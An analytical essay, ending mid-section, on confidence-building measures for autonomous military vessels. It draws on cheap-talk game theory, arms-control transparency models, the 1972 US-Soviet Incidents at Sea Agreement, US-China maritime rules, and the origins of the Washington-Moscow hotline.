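Many economists think this goes too far. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that talk reliably produces good outcomes and the view that nobody should ever believe it. Whether talk is believable depends on how far the speaker and the listener want the same thing. A speaker who wants exactly what the listener wants has no reason to lie, but words are useless when one side's gain is always the other's loss. Most disputes fall in between. The Nobel Prize committee's background paper on Aumann and Thomas Schelling (2005) credits Schelling with stressing that almost all such decisions mix conflicting and common interests.

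Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled what happens when two sides' interests partly align. One side knows a fact and sends a message about it, and the other then takes an action that affects them both. For example, A knows how safe its vessels are, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely, and B chooses how relaxed to be around them on the same scale. B wants its choice to match the true safety level. A wants B to be 0.1 more relaxed than that, but no more, because an overconfident B might sail into a collision.

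A cannot credibly report an exact figure, since B would expect A to inflate it. But A can credibly say either "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and B responds with the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the true figure is 0.2, A would like B to choose 0.3. Since 0.15 is closer to that than 0.65 is, A does best by admitting that the figure is below 0.3. If the true figure is 0.5, A does best by saying "above 0.3", which is also true. If A wants B to be more relaxed still, choosing at least 0.25 above the true figure, B should ignore whatever A says.

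So a rough statement can be believable when a precise one would not be. B also learns more from the admission than from the reassurance, because the admission covers a narrower range.

A and B plausibly share an interest in avoiding an accidental war, since A loses badly if its software fails and B mistakes the failure for an attack. But CNAS observed in 2021 that the United States, China and Russia did not clearly share interests in cyberspace, which made it hard to design rules that all three would follow. By this logic, B has more reason to believe A about a collision at sea than about an intrusion into B's networks.

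Even a speaker who always wants to reassure can sometimes be informative. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, describes a seller with two products who wants a sale and does not care which one the customer buys. The seller can honestly say which is better, and under the example's assumptions this raises the chance of a sale from a half to two thirds. Similarly, A may always want B to worry less about A's fleet but have no reason to lie about which of two vessel types needs the wider berth. Wolitzky warns that such results may not hold if the speaker's preferences change slightly. For example, if A planned to use one type in an attack, it would no longer be indifferent between them.

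### How far an excuse should move the listener

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much the minister's call is worth. Suppose that before the call B puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 30%. An innocent state says "accident" 95% of the time (occasionally it says nothing, or denies that the vessel is its own). If an attacker says "accident" with probability *q*, B's new estimate is

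0.30 × *q* ÷ (0.30 × *q* + 0.70 × 0.95).

With *q* at 60%, this is 0.18 divided by 0.845, or about 21%. The same method gives B's estimate if no excuse arrives.

| How often an attacker says "accident" | Chance of attack after the excuse | Chance of attack if no excuse comes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30% | 30% |
| 60% | about 21% | about 77% |
| 20% | about 8% | about 87% |

The sceptics are describing the first row. In the other two rows, offering the excuse helps and failing to offer it alarms the rival, so a government that stays silent for legal reasons or out of embarrassment takes a considerable risk.

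The starting estimate also matters. If B already thinks an attack is 80% likely because the collision happened during a crisis, the excuse in the second row lowers that estimate only to about 72%.

But an attacker may choose not to claim an accident, even if the claim might prevent retaliation. One reason is that many attacks are meant as messages. If A rammed the frigate to drive B out of disputed waters, calling it a software fault would defeat the purpose. An attacker may also want to protect its reputation for honesty. *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) describes Anne Sartori's argument that states avoid bluffing because they will need to be believed in later disputes. A state with a large autonomous fleet will probably have real accidents to explain, and a false claim now could make those explanations harder to believe. This concern would not restrain a government planning a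 single decisive attack.

A can also make its excuse more credible by accepting some loss. It might pay for the damage and keep every vessel of that type in port until engineers find the fault. An innocent state would dislike this but could bear it, whereas an attacker would be giving up the vessels it needs for its next attack.

### Notice beforehand and details afterwards

Economists have often assumed either that people can withhold facts but cannot lie about them, or that they can lie without penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats these as two ends of a continuum, and most of what A could say about its vessel falls between them. The aim of good CBM design is to move statements towards the end where lying is hard.

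Prior notice does this by committing A to a description before anyone knows what will happen. In its March exercise notice, A states that a vessel will stop and show two red lights if it loses its radio link. In April a vessel hits the frigate, stops and shows the lights. If half of genuine failures would look like this, but only one attack in ten would because most attackers would want the vessel to keep moving, B's estimate of the probability of an attack falls to about 5%, from the 21% it had reached after the excuse.

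An attacker who had read the notice could programme the vessel to ram the frigate, then stop and show the lights. The notice therefore makes a false excuse harder to stage, but an attacker can also learn from it what to stage. Its value depends on whether the announced behaviour would hinder an attack, as stopping beside the frigate would but showing lights alone would not.

After the event, A can offer details that B can compare with its own records. B has no way to check "The software failed", but it could check the jamming time in "Jamming began at 14:10 and the vessel lost satellite positioning at 14:12" if its receivers recorded the same jamming. Each additional detail is another chance for a liar to be wrong, but an innocent state that is still investigating can be wrong too, so A would do well to say which details it is sure of.

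Research on simpler games also distinguishes statements made before acting from those made afterwards, when a player already knows which message would be convenient. *Believing when Credible* (Schlag and Vida, 2015) models talk about future plans separately from talk about past actions. In Charness's experiment, sending messages before choosing what to do helped people cooperate, and behaviour changed when Charness reversed the order.

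### Enough openness, but not too much

A could also let B check its statements through inspection. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states seldom allow this. They model one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. An agreement must make the first state open enough for the second to have a good chance of catching it cheating (the transparency requirement). But it must not reveal so much that the second state might gain more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the agreement (the security requirement). If the transparency requirement demands more openness than the security requirement allows, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would be better off with one.

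The lower limit comes from comparing what a cheat stands to gain and lose. Leaving out the discount for delay, their condition is

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects one that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides together gain from having the agreement, G is what the cheating state gains from success compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the programme. If λ is 0.2, S is 10 and k is 1, the watching state needs a 12.5% chance of detection when G is 20 and a 62.5% chance when G is 40.

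The upper limit depends on what else an inspector would see. Between the world wars, the British Admiralty worried that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Ministers feared that France would then stop trusting Britain's guarantee against a German attack.

Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections in Iraq after his weapons programmes had stopped, because visits to his palaces and his security service could help the people trying to overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Refusing inspection is weak evidence of guilt when inspectors would also see the state's other secrets.

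#### Where partial transparency fits

CBMs don't limit weapons, so a state usually gains less by breaking one than by breaking an arms limit. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, G is small and the lower limit falls, so a little disclosure may be enough. Partial transparency works best in cases like this. For example, A would gain only a little by hiding a naval exercise it had promised to announce, and B would have a fair chance of seeing the ships.

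A promise to test weapons thoroughly is different because skipping six months of trials might put A's vessels at sea before B's, so G is large, and B has almost no chance of detecting the omission. Publishing the names of the offices that approve each system is safe for A mainly because B learns so little from it. This measure avoids the trade-off by omitting what B most wanted to know.

One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask what B would do differently after reading the disclosure. If A says that six uncrewed vessels will be off its coast on 13 April, B may decide not to put its fleet on alert. B would probably do nothing differently after seeing a chart of A's approval process.

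Coe and Vaynman also assume that a state will already have revealed any fact that helps it, with or without an agreement. If so, what A volunteers about its military AI will tend to be flattering or harmless, and B should pay attention to what is missing. But B cannot tell whether A is hiding a weakness or a strength.

Even a limited disclosure can reveal too much. Coe and Vaynman count voluntary reports as a form of openness because rivals can draw conclusions from them that the reporting state did not intend. If A's yearly return shows that it began paying for trials in fog only last spring, B may conclude that the vessels A already has at sea can detect very little in fog.

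Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* gives another reason for caution about self-reporting between rivals. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, including measures against accidental war. She argues that states tend to accept light reporting when they used to expect good behaviour from each other but have become less sure of it. States that used to expect cheating, but have become less sure of that, want intensive monitoring before they risk cooperating. The United States and China look much more like the second group, which suggests that they will have to limit the reports they exchange to matters where neither could gain much by lying.

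### Rules about visible conduct

Some rules require no openness. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited battleships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one before long. Governments could not agree on similar limits for air forces, partly because a factory making airliners could switch to bombers.

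Military AI is more like the aircraft factory. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma of states that want to restrain a military technology without giving up its civilian uses. Coe and Vaynman likewise expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships. But B can still follow an autonomous warship's movements on radar, and the state with the most reason to watch is the one with a frigate nearby.

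If B observes 100 encounters and A's vessels keep their distance in all of them, B can be fairly confident that they break the rule less than about 3% of the time. But this holds only while the software and the conditions stay the same, and A can change the software overnight.

#### When rules enforce themselves

B also needs A to have a reason to obey. The easiest rules are those that neither side wants to break as long as the other follows them. Suppose A announces that its vessels will turn to starboard when they meet another ship head-on. A would gain nothing by misleading B, because their ships would collide. Game theorists call such a promise self-committing, since A wants to keep it if B believes it, and self-signalling, since A wants B to believe it only if A means to keep it. The promise in Aumann's example is self-committing but not self-signalling.

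Most military rules require a state to give up some advantage, and these rules survive only if the state cares about what happens next. Fearon, a political scientist, notes that scholars commonly modeled arms racing as a prisoner's dilemma and possible cooperation as a repeated one. Suppose that each side gets 3 in every round in which both obey. A side that breaks the rule gets 5 once, then the rule collapses and both get 1 in every later round. Obeying is the better choice if a state values the next round at least half as much as the present one. If breaking the rule yields 9 instead of 5, the state has to value the next round at least three quarters as much, and governments at war may not be that patient.

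#### Submarines and the prize rules

Navies had more to gain from breaking maritime prize law once they used submarines, because a submarine had to surface to obey it. The law required a warship to see a merchant crew to safety before sinking their ship, and a submarine had no room for the crew. Britain made obeying the law more dangerous by arming merchant ships and sending out decoys with hidden guns.

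Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone in February 1915. After American protests over lost lives, it promised in May 1916 to follow the rules again, then abandoned them in February 1917. German naval leaders knew that this would probably bring the United States into the war, but they calculated that Britain would run out of shipping before American troops could make a difference. Sinkings rose steeply that spring.

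Submarine crews gained an immediate advantage from breaking the rules, since they could attack without surfacing. Germany did not benefit in the end, because the United States declared war in April and Britain held out, but the rules had already collapsed by then. They collapsed because obeying them meant giving up surprise, which was most of what made a submarine useful. Better monitoring would not have saved the rules, since everyone could already see the sinkings.

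Anyone drafting an autonomous incidents agreement could ask of each rule which systems it would hinder. A rule requiring lights at night would barely burden an uncrewed patrol boat, but it would defeat the purpose of a craft built to avoid detection.

### How these measures could do harm

So far the worst result has been a measure that does nothing. Some could leave both sides worse off.

B might relax when it should not. In September 1950, American officials judged that China was very unlikely to intervene in Korea. Slantchev writes in *Feigning Weakness* that the lack of obvious military preparations was a crucial factor in that judgment. Chinese forces entered the war within weeks. Preparations involving software would be even harder to see, so a run of accurate exercise notices might reassure B about what the notices leave out. According to CNAS, a state that cuts its military AI because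 it trusts a rival's code of conduct will be exposed if the rival cheats. CNAS thinks democracies may be most at risk because their bureaucracies are more likely to make them comply.

A rival can also cause this mistake on purpose. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, give the example of the 1935 naval accord, which limited the German fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's. Hitler signed it without intending to comply, and Goebbels said in 1940 that Germany had kept its enemies in the dark until it was well armed. The Soviet Union's false declarations on biological weapons are another example. Such agreements and declarations are worse than silence if the honest side would otherwise have stayed on guard.

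Honest disclosure can also backfire. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, find that a small country has less reason to acquire weapons when its rivals are unsure whether it already has them, because the uncertainty helps deter them. Similarly, a navy with mediocre AI may decide it has to build more if a data exchange reveals how little it has. In the same model, however, ambiguity does not always protect the small country from attack.

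Announcements might also affect the government that makes them. In laboratory experiments by Tingley and Walter, people who sent costless threats deterred some opponents in the early rounds but then became more eager to fight. If governments behave the same way, one that publicly warns that its ship will return fire could become more willing to fight.

#### Excuses that people believe

A state may also take more risks because it expects its excuses to work, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose that a patrol by a poorly tested vessel is worth 3 to A and has a 5% chance of causing a serious incident. If B always retaliates after an incident, at a loss to A of 100, each patrol has an expected loss of 5, so A keeps the vessel in port. Now suppose that a hotline and an incident agreement persuade B to accept the excuse four times out of five. The expected loss falls to 1, so A sends the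 vessel out. B now retaliates after about one patrol in a hundred, whereas before there were no patrols and no retaliation.

This happens only if fear of retaliation was keeping the vessel in port. If A was going to send it anyway, the same arrangements cut retaliation from five patrols in a hundred to one in a hundred. Pairing any channel for excuses with a penalty for using it, such as automatic compensation, would therefore help, because A would still have a reason to finish its tests.

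If B becomes known for accepting excuses, attackers may adapt, and a larger share of the collisions B suffers may be deliberate. If that share rises from 30% to 50% and attackers still say "accident" 60% of the time, B should put the chance of an attack at about 39% after hearing the excuse. That is higher than its 30% estimate before the agreement existed.

### How far to trust the models

The numbers in these examples are invented, and they show how the conclusions depend on the assumptions. For example, a different figure for how often attackers lie would change the advice to B's captain, and no theory provides that figure.

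Cheap talk can help in some cases, and one consistent model of such a case is enough to refute the claim that it never can. Baliga and Sjöström (2004) describe how a few aggressive governments could start an arms race among many peaceful ones. Suppose 2% of governments would arm whatever happened. A few more would arm to avoid a 2% risk of facing an armed rival while unarmed. That raises the risk to perhaps 5%, which persuades others to arm, and under some conditions every government ends up arming.

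When governments in the model can talk first, the chance of an arms race falls almost to zero, as long as aggressive governments are rare enough. Aggressive and peaceful governments both claim to be peaceful, as the sceptics would predict. Talk still works because governments in the middle, which want above all to match their rival, are willing to sound hawkish to settle what both sides will do. Because they identify themselves, peaceful messages from the remaining governments are more believable, even though aggressive governments send them too.

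Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, reach a much more pessimistic result by changing what the governments are unsure about. Their two states may trust each other's motives but receive slightly unreliable information about whether military technology favours the attacker. Each can be sure that it does not, and sure that the other side is sure, and still have doubts further along this chain of beliefs about each other's beliefs. In the model these doubts are enough to stop both from cooperating, and in many versions talking beforehand does not help. Nobody yet knows whether autonomous weapons will favour attackers, so this model fits military AI at least as well as Baliga and Sjöström's more hopeful one. Baliga and Sjöström also say that talk cannot solve a problem caused by faulty warning systems, and that their results do not apply to decisions about starting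 a war when striking first brings a large advantage.

Theory also doesn't settle whether the listener will pay attention. Wolitzky points out that every cheap-talk game has an equilibrium in which the listener ignores all messages and the speaker has no reason to make them meaningful. Experiments provide some evidence on this question. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found that communication generally moved players towards the better outcome. But agreements were fragile, as Aumann had argued, when players wanted each other to cooperate whatever they themselves planned to do.

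The players in such experiments are individuals with time to think. In the frigate example, A's foreign ministry may sincerely call the incident an accident when A's navy arranged it, and B's captain has four minutes to decide whether to believe the ministry.

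## Historical record: rules for encounters at sea and in the air

American and Soviet captains often faced decisions like this in the 1960s. Their ships bumped each other on purpose, their aircraft flew low over each other's decks, and crews aimed weapons at the other side to simulate attacks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes of the carrier USS *Essex*, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea while attempting another, killing its crew. Soviet warships also collided with the destroyer USS *Walker*, which was trying to keep them away from a carrier's flight operations. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes nearly a decade of such encounters before the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972.

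The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. The negotiations then took only two sessions of nine days. An encyclopedia entry, *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes the speed to practical discussion between naval staffs. John Warner, the American navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement on 25 May, during the Moscow summit.

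Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, give three reasons why Moscow changed its mind. The most important was probably fear of escalation. A 1970 Soviet exercise involving more than 200 ships had shown how many vessels a single collision could draw in. A Soviet interpreter also said privately that naval leaders doubted some of their young captains had the maturity or ship-handling skills for such encounters. The second reason was that Soviet ships were by then spying off American coasts, where they were exposed to the same harassment as American ships off Soviet coasts. The third was détente, the easing of relations in the early 1970s.

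### What the agreement requires

The provisions are mostly about seamanship. According to *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016), ships must stay well clear of each other and must not hinder the other side's formations, or its ships while they are launching aircraft or taking on supplies. A ship spying on another must keep far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes, and they may not launch objects towards the other side's ships or light up their bridges. Pilots must approach with "the greatest caution and prudence" and may not perform aerobatics over ships.

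Both sides signal their intentions in codes that sailors everywhere use. They broadcast warnings of dangerous activities, usually three to five days ahead. After a collision or other incident, they exchange information through the naval attachés in Washington and Moscow, and delegations meet every year to review how the agreement is working. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to civilian ships.

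None of these rules involves inspection. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the agreement does not directly affect the size, weaponry or structure of either side's forces. A Soviet captain could comply without revealing anything about his missiles, and an American crew could see from its own ship whether he had complied.

The agreement excludes encounters between submarines, at American insistence. It also sets no minimum distances between ships and aircraft. The Soviets wanted fixed distances, but the Americans wanted general standards of conduct and got them by agreeing that a committee would study distances later. Moss, a historian writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, found the issue still unresolved 45 years after the signing, with a Russian admiral complaining in 2016 that the agreement failed to specify how close was too close.

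### Did the agreement reduce incidents?

Pedrozo gives the most specific figure, writing that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. Pedrozo takes it from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral, and does not say what counted as an incident. So large a fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could reflect a change in what officers recorded.

The count could be biased in either direction. After 1972 American captains had a new reason to report close passes, because their delegates could raise them at the annual meeting, which would have increased the count. But an office that began counting only breaches of the agreement would have recorded fewer incidents. Reporting was still poor in 2022, when the U.S. Navy told its commands that they were underreporting incidents with Russia and that this weakened the American position at the annual talks.

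Bogart's *Incidents at Sea*, a review of the historian David Winkler's book of the same name, reports that Winkler lists some 250 adversarial encounters. The book covers 1945 to 2016, but at 100 incidents a year, that many would have occurred in two and a half years, so Winkler either listed only a selection or used a much stricter definition. John Lehman, then navy secretary, said in 1985 that the frequency of incidents was "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. This evidence supports a real fall but doesn't establish its exact size.

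Détente alone might explain the fall in incidents. The two governments signed nearly a dozen agreements at the same summit, and crews on both sides presumably noticed the change of mood. Redden and Saunders also describe a marked drop in maritime incidents from late 1968 through 1969, three years before the agreement, and list American statements of concern as one of several causes. But incidents rose again in 1970. The calm after 1972 seems to have outlasted détente, since Lehman was speaking more than five years after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

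Another possibility is that the two fleets met less often. None of these sources counts all encounters, including the uneventful ones, so they can't be used to test this. The best evidence against it is the Yom Kippur War of 1973, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides. Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between them and partly credits the agreement. However, both governments had other strong reasons for caution at the time.

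Alternatively, the navies may already have wanted to behave better. The Soviet navy had doubts about young captains, and Winkler, as cited by Redden and Saunders, adds that it wanted protection for a growing merchant fleet and enjoyed the prestige of dealing with the Americans as an equal. If so, the agreement helped willing parties rather than restraining reluctant ones. In theory, this kind of rule should last because a collision hurts both sides.

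The agreement's success probably depended mostly on the navies' willingness to avoid incidents. It made that willingness easier to act on by defining misconduct and providing a channel for complaints. Warner, who negotiated the agreement and so was not a neutral judge, later wrote that it had greatly reduced incidents. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) suggests that it succeeded partly because naval officers ran it, rather than career diplomats. An officer at the annual review might have to deal with the other side's ships on his next posting.

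#### Later crises

In February 1988 two Soviet frigates deliberately bumped the USS *Caron* and the USS *Yorktown* off Crimea. The American ships had entered waters that the Soviet Union claimed as its territorial sea, to challenge a Soviet rule that foreign warships needed permission to pass through. The 1972 agreement set rules for how ships should behave on the high seas, but it could not settle who was allowed into those waters. The two governments dealt with that question separately in September 1989, when the Soviet Union accepted that warships may make innocent passage (crossing a territorial sea without threatening the coastal state) without permission.

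Relations worsened again after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. In April 2016, Russian attack aircraft repeatedly flew low over the destroyer USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic. In February 2017, a Russian attack aircraft flew within 200 yards of the USS *Porter* at more than 500 knots. That November, a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft over the Black Sea.

Opinions differ on what these encounters show about the agreement. Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, called the earliest ones "rare hiccups" in a 44-year accord. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Countering Russia at Sea* describes a game of chicken that the American navy was losing. A list of bad encounters is not enough to show which view is right, because it omits the encounters that went well.

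The meetings proved durable. Copp's *Navy chief* (2016) reported that the annual review still took place that year, although the two navies had stopped talking regularly because of Crimea. The U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018) records another review in Moscow in July 2018. But according to Moss, there have also been gaps of several years, so politics has affected even this channel.

### The United States and China

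The United States and China began with meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 and added detailed rules later. Redden and Saunders found that the Americans wanted to use the meetings to work out procedures for ships and aircraft, while the Chinese wanted to discuss broader political and military issues.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance aircraft about seventy miles off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the EP-3 made an emergency landing. American calls to Beijing went unanswered, and China held the EP-3's crew for eleven days. Officers discussed the collision at two meetings that year under the 1998 agreement but did not resolve the dispute behind it.

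The encounters continued in a different form. In March 2009 two Chinese cargo ships tried to snag the sonar cable that the surveillance ship USNS *Impeccable* was towing, then stopped in its path and forced it to make an emergency stop. Three Chinese government vessels were nearby, one of them from the navy. Pedrozo says that China's oceanographic and fisheries agencies carried out most of the harassment between 2005 and 2009. Pedrozo opposed a navy-to-navy agreement with China and has an interest in stressing its gaps, but is right that it would not have bound those agencies.

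In 2014 the two governments agreed on rules of behaviour for encounters at sea, and a 2015 supplement covered encounters in the air. More than 20 Pacific countries, including both, also adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea in 2014. The non-binding code sets out safe speeds and distances, signals and standard phrases, and what to do if a ship becomes disabled. gCaptain's *Pacific Accord on Maritime Code Could Help Prevent Conflicts* quotes officers who called it no more than a "rules of the road" manual and said it was not meant to resolve territorial disputes.

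There is some evidence that the new rules helped. In late 2015, American officials told Marine Link that the rules had helped prevent any repeat of the worst recent encounters, one involving the cruiser USS *Cowpens* in December 2013 and one between military aircraft in August 2014. But the rules were barely a year old at the time. In December 2022, a Chinese pilot flew within 20 feet of an American military aircraft over the South China Sea. *Modernizing Sino-U.S. Confidence-Building Measures* (Witherspoon, Wichterman and Singh, 2024) uses this incident to show how easily a collision could start a crisis.

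#### Why the rules did not stop the encounters

Part of the answer is that the United States and China disagree about what foreign militaries may do in a coastal state's exclusive economic zone, which ordinarily extends 200 nautical miles from the coast. The coastal state controls fishing and other resources there. The United States, like most countries, holds that foreign militaries may operate and gather intelligence in the zone. China regards surveillance in its zone as hostile and claims a right to restrict it. China can therefore object to an American survey ship's presence even when the ship follows every rule of navigation.

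Redden and Saunders argue that China harassed these ships and aircraft partly to make surveillance riskier and so persuade Washington to do less of it. They compare this to what Thomas Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which one side deliberately raises the risk of an accident. The tactic works only if the other side fears an accident more. In one dialogue, a Chinese officer told American counterparts that his side cared about its people's safety but cared more about national security.

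Redden and Saunders conclude that the rules at sea were already adequate by 2012 and that China sometimes chose not to follow them. They point out that most Chinese intercepts of American aircraft passed without incident, so Chinese pilots evidently knew how to fly safely. Safety rules seem to have worked when neither side was trying to send a message, but they could do little to stop an officer from deliberately ordering an unsafe manoeuvre.

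Soviet spy ships operated close to the United States, which gave the Soviet Union a reason for restraint that China lacked. Redden and Saunders thought China's calculations might change over 10 to 15 years as its navy grew and sailed further from home. SIPRI's *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (2023) reports that Chinese ships now appear more often in European waters and predicts that navies will meet more frequently. But the 20-foot pass came ten years after Redden and Saunders's forecast, and it suggests that a larger navy had not yet made China more tolerant near home.

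Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* proposes using the yearly review of incidents under the 1998 agreement to discuss disputed legal terms such as "due regard" and "peaceful purposes". This would at least address the right problem. The Soviet precedent of 1989 is encouraging, but Moscow had a global navy that benefited from free passage.

### Encounters with uncrewed systems

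In December 2016 the USNS *Bowditch*, a survey ship that a Chinese frigate had threatened in 2001, was recovering two underwater drones off the Philippines. A Chinese naval vessel sent out a small boat and took one of them while the Americans protested by radio. Beijing said its sailors had removed an unidentified object to protect shipping, and returned the drone five days later.

In the second, more violent case, Russian fighters dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea on 14 March 2023 and flew in front of it. The drone then went down in the sea. The United States said one of the fighters had struck it, but Russia denied any contact. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, says the Russian pilots' conduct would have violated the 1972 agreement if the American aircraft had carried a crew.

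The 1972 agreement's definition of aircraft covers only manned ones. The 1958 convention on the high seas, reprinted in English in East Germany's law gazette (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1974), defines a warship as a naval vessel under a commissioned officer and "manned by a crew who are under regular naval discipline". An uncrewed patrol vessel does not meet that definition, even if it belongs to a navy, flies its flag and carries missiles.

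Shugart found similar gaps in the newer rules. The 2014 US-China rules and the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea both appear to exclude uncrewed warships. Under the US-China rules, commanders should not shine lights at a ship's bridge or lasers at its personnel, but the rules do not mention blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link. They also forbid boarding or salvaging the other side's military vessels without consent. That rule is the closest to what happened in 2016, but it is doubtful that an underwater drone counts as a vessel. The ordinary collision regulations are also written for ships with a master on board, and would need new provisions on lights, sound signals, distress calls and the responsibility of remote operators.

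The United States could close part of the gap on its own by declaring that it will apply these rules to uncrewed craft. Shugart thinks allies might join, though China might be suspicious of rules that its rival had written first. A negotiated amendment would avoid that problem and could be short.

Extending the definitions would not make a machine able to comply. The table lists the main provisions of 1972 and what an autonomous vessel would need to follow each one without help from shore.

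| Rule | What an autonomous vessel would need |
|---|---|
| Stay well clear of other ships | Sensors that detect and identify them, software that predicts their course, and a working definition of "well clear" |
| Do not hinder formations or flight operations | The ability to recognise what a group of ships is doing from its movements and signals |
| Do not simulate attacks | Controls that keep weapons from following other ships; a gun mounted with a tracking camera might aim at everything the camera watches |
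| Use and answer signals | Equipment to read lights, flags and radio calls, and a way to reply when the link to its operators has failed |
| Warn of dangerous activities | Limits that keep the vessel within the area and times that staff ashore have announced |
| Exchange information after incidents | Reliable records, and an owner who has decided in advance which ones to release |

Most of this is engineering, and some of it is already feasible. The last row may be the hardest for a navy to accept. After a collision between crewed ships, officers can describe what they saw without handing over their equipment. For an autonomous vessel, the best evidence of a mistake is its sensor log, which could also reveal the range of its sensors and what it fails to recognise.

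Shugart would add a signal, with no equivalent in 1972, that an uncrewed craft has "gone rogue" and is no longer under effective control. This could help the captain of B's frigate a great deal. But A would have to admit within minutes that it had lost control of a warship, and a fault that disabled the steering might also disable the signal.

### How far the precedent carries over

Rules about visible conduct still work for uncrewed craft, at least on the surface and in the air, and cameras and satellite positioning have made breaches easier to document since 1972. The 1972 agreement offers little help underwater, because its negotiators deliberately left out encounters between submarines and because rivals see much less of what happens there.

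The vague wording may work less well for AI systems. "Well clear" worked between officers who had learned roughly the same seamanship, but two navies' systems might interpret it differently. Fixed distances would suit machines better. Moss already favoured reconsidering them for aircraft, because radar and satellite navigation make distances easy to measure.

The American objections remain, though. Pedrozo warns that China would use talks about stand-off distances to push surveillance away from its coast. Negotiators for the proposed autonomous incidents agreement could tie the distances to ships and aircraft instead of to territory. Even then, if a vessel always turns away at 500 metres, a few fishing boats could herd it out of disputed waters without touching it.

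A machine also has no career at stake and does not attend the annual review. People would still attend, and in one respect they might get more done. In 1975 an admiral who accepted a complaint could discipline one captain, whereas a navy that accepts a complaint about its software can correct every vessel of that type. But one undiscovered fault could also cause all those vessels to make the same dangerous turn, wherever they operate. The delegates might be unable to explain the turn, which would make it harder to build the kind of trust that naval officers developed by discussing each other's decisions.

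The larger difference is that only one side may have to fear a collision. American and Soviet sailors could both drown in one, so each side had a reason to follow the rules even when nobody was enforcing them. If A's uncrewed vessel and B's frigate steer straight at each other, only B's crew is in danger. A could use cheap uncrewed craft for the bumping and close passes that crews gave up in the 1970s, and B's captain would have to give way or open fire.

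Shugart sees a possible benefit. Although governments may fight over machines more readily, they may also find it easier to back down afterwards because nobody has died. The two drone incidents fit that view, because neither led to further fighting. But in both cases people chose to interfere with a machine that posed no immediate threat to them. Operators were flying the MQ-9 remotely, and the underwater drone was collecting ocean data, so neither case shows what a crew will do when an armed autonomous vessel turns towards it.

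Conditions like those that persuaded Moscow to negotiate could return. An admiral who distrusts the navy's software has much the same motive as the Soviet leaders who doubted their young captains. As more countries send uncrewed craft far from home, more of them will have craft that a rival can seize, blind or jam. A peacetime ban on such interference would be a modest place to start, since it would protect both sides' drones. Seizures are also visible, although a navy may find it hard to prove that an unresponsive drone was jammed.

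## Historical record: crisis hotlines and the new US-China AI channel

The Incidents at Sea Agreement handled complaints through naval attachés and an annual meeting, which was too slow for a crisis that could become a war within hours. For such a crisis, Washington and Moscow had a direct link, which they had agreed to set up in June 1963. The Cuban Missile Crisis had shown why they needed one. A long letter from Nikita Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach John Kennedy, and the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled handing coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle.

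### The line between Washington and Moscow

The Washington-Moscow hotline opened on 30 August 1963. It was a teletype circuit, not the red telephone usually shown in films. Typed messages travelled by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language, and the recipient translated. The two governments preferred text because leaders talking through interpreters might misunderstand each other or answer too quickly. Operators tested the line every hour. They encrypted messages with a commercially available machine and single-use key tapes, so neither side had to reveal its own cipher equipment.

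The leaders first used the link in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when Israel attacked Egypt and Premier Alexei Kosygin wrote to Lyndon Johnson about a ceasefire. They exchanged about twenty messages in six days. The message most relevant to accidents came on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship USS *Liberty*. Johnson told Kosygin that Israel had apparently hit the ship in error and that aircraft from an American carrier were on their way to it only to investigate. Kosygin answered about an hour later that he had passed the message to Egypt's president.

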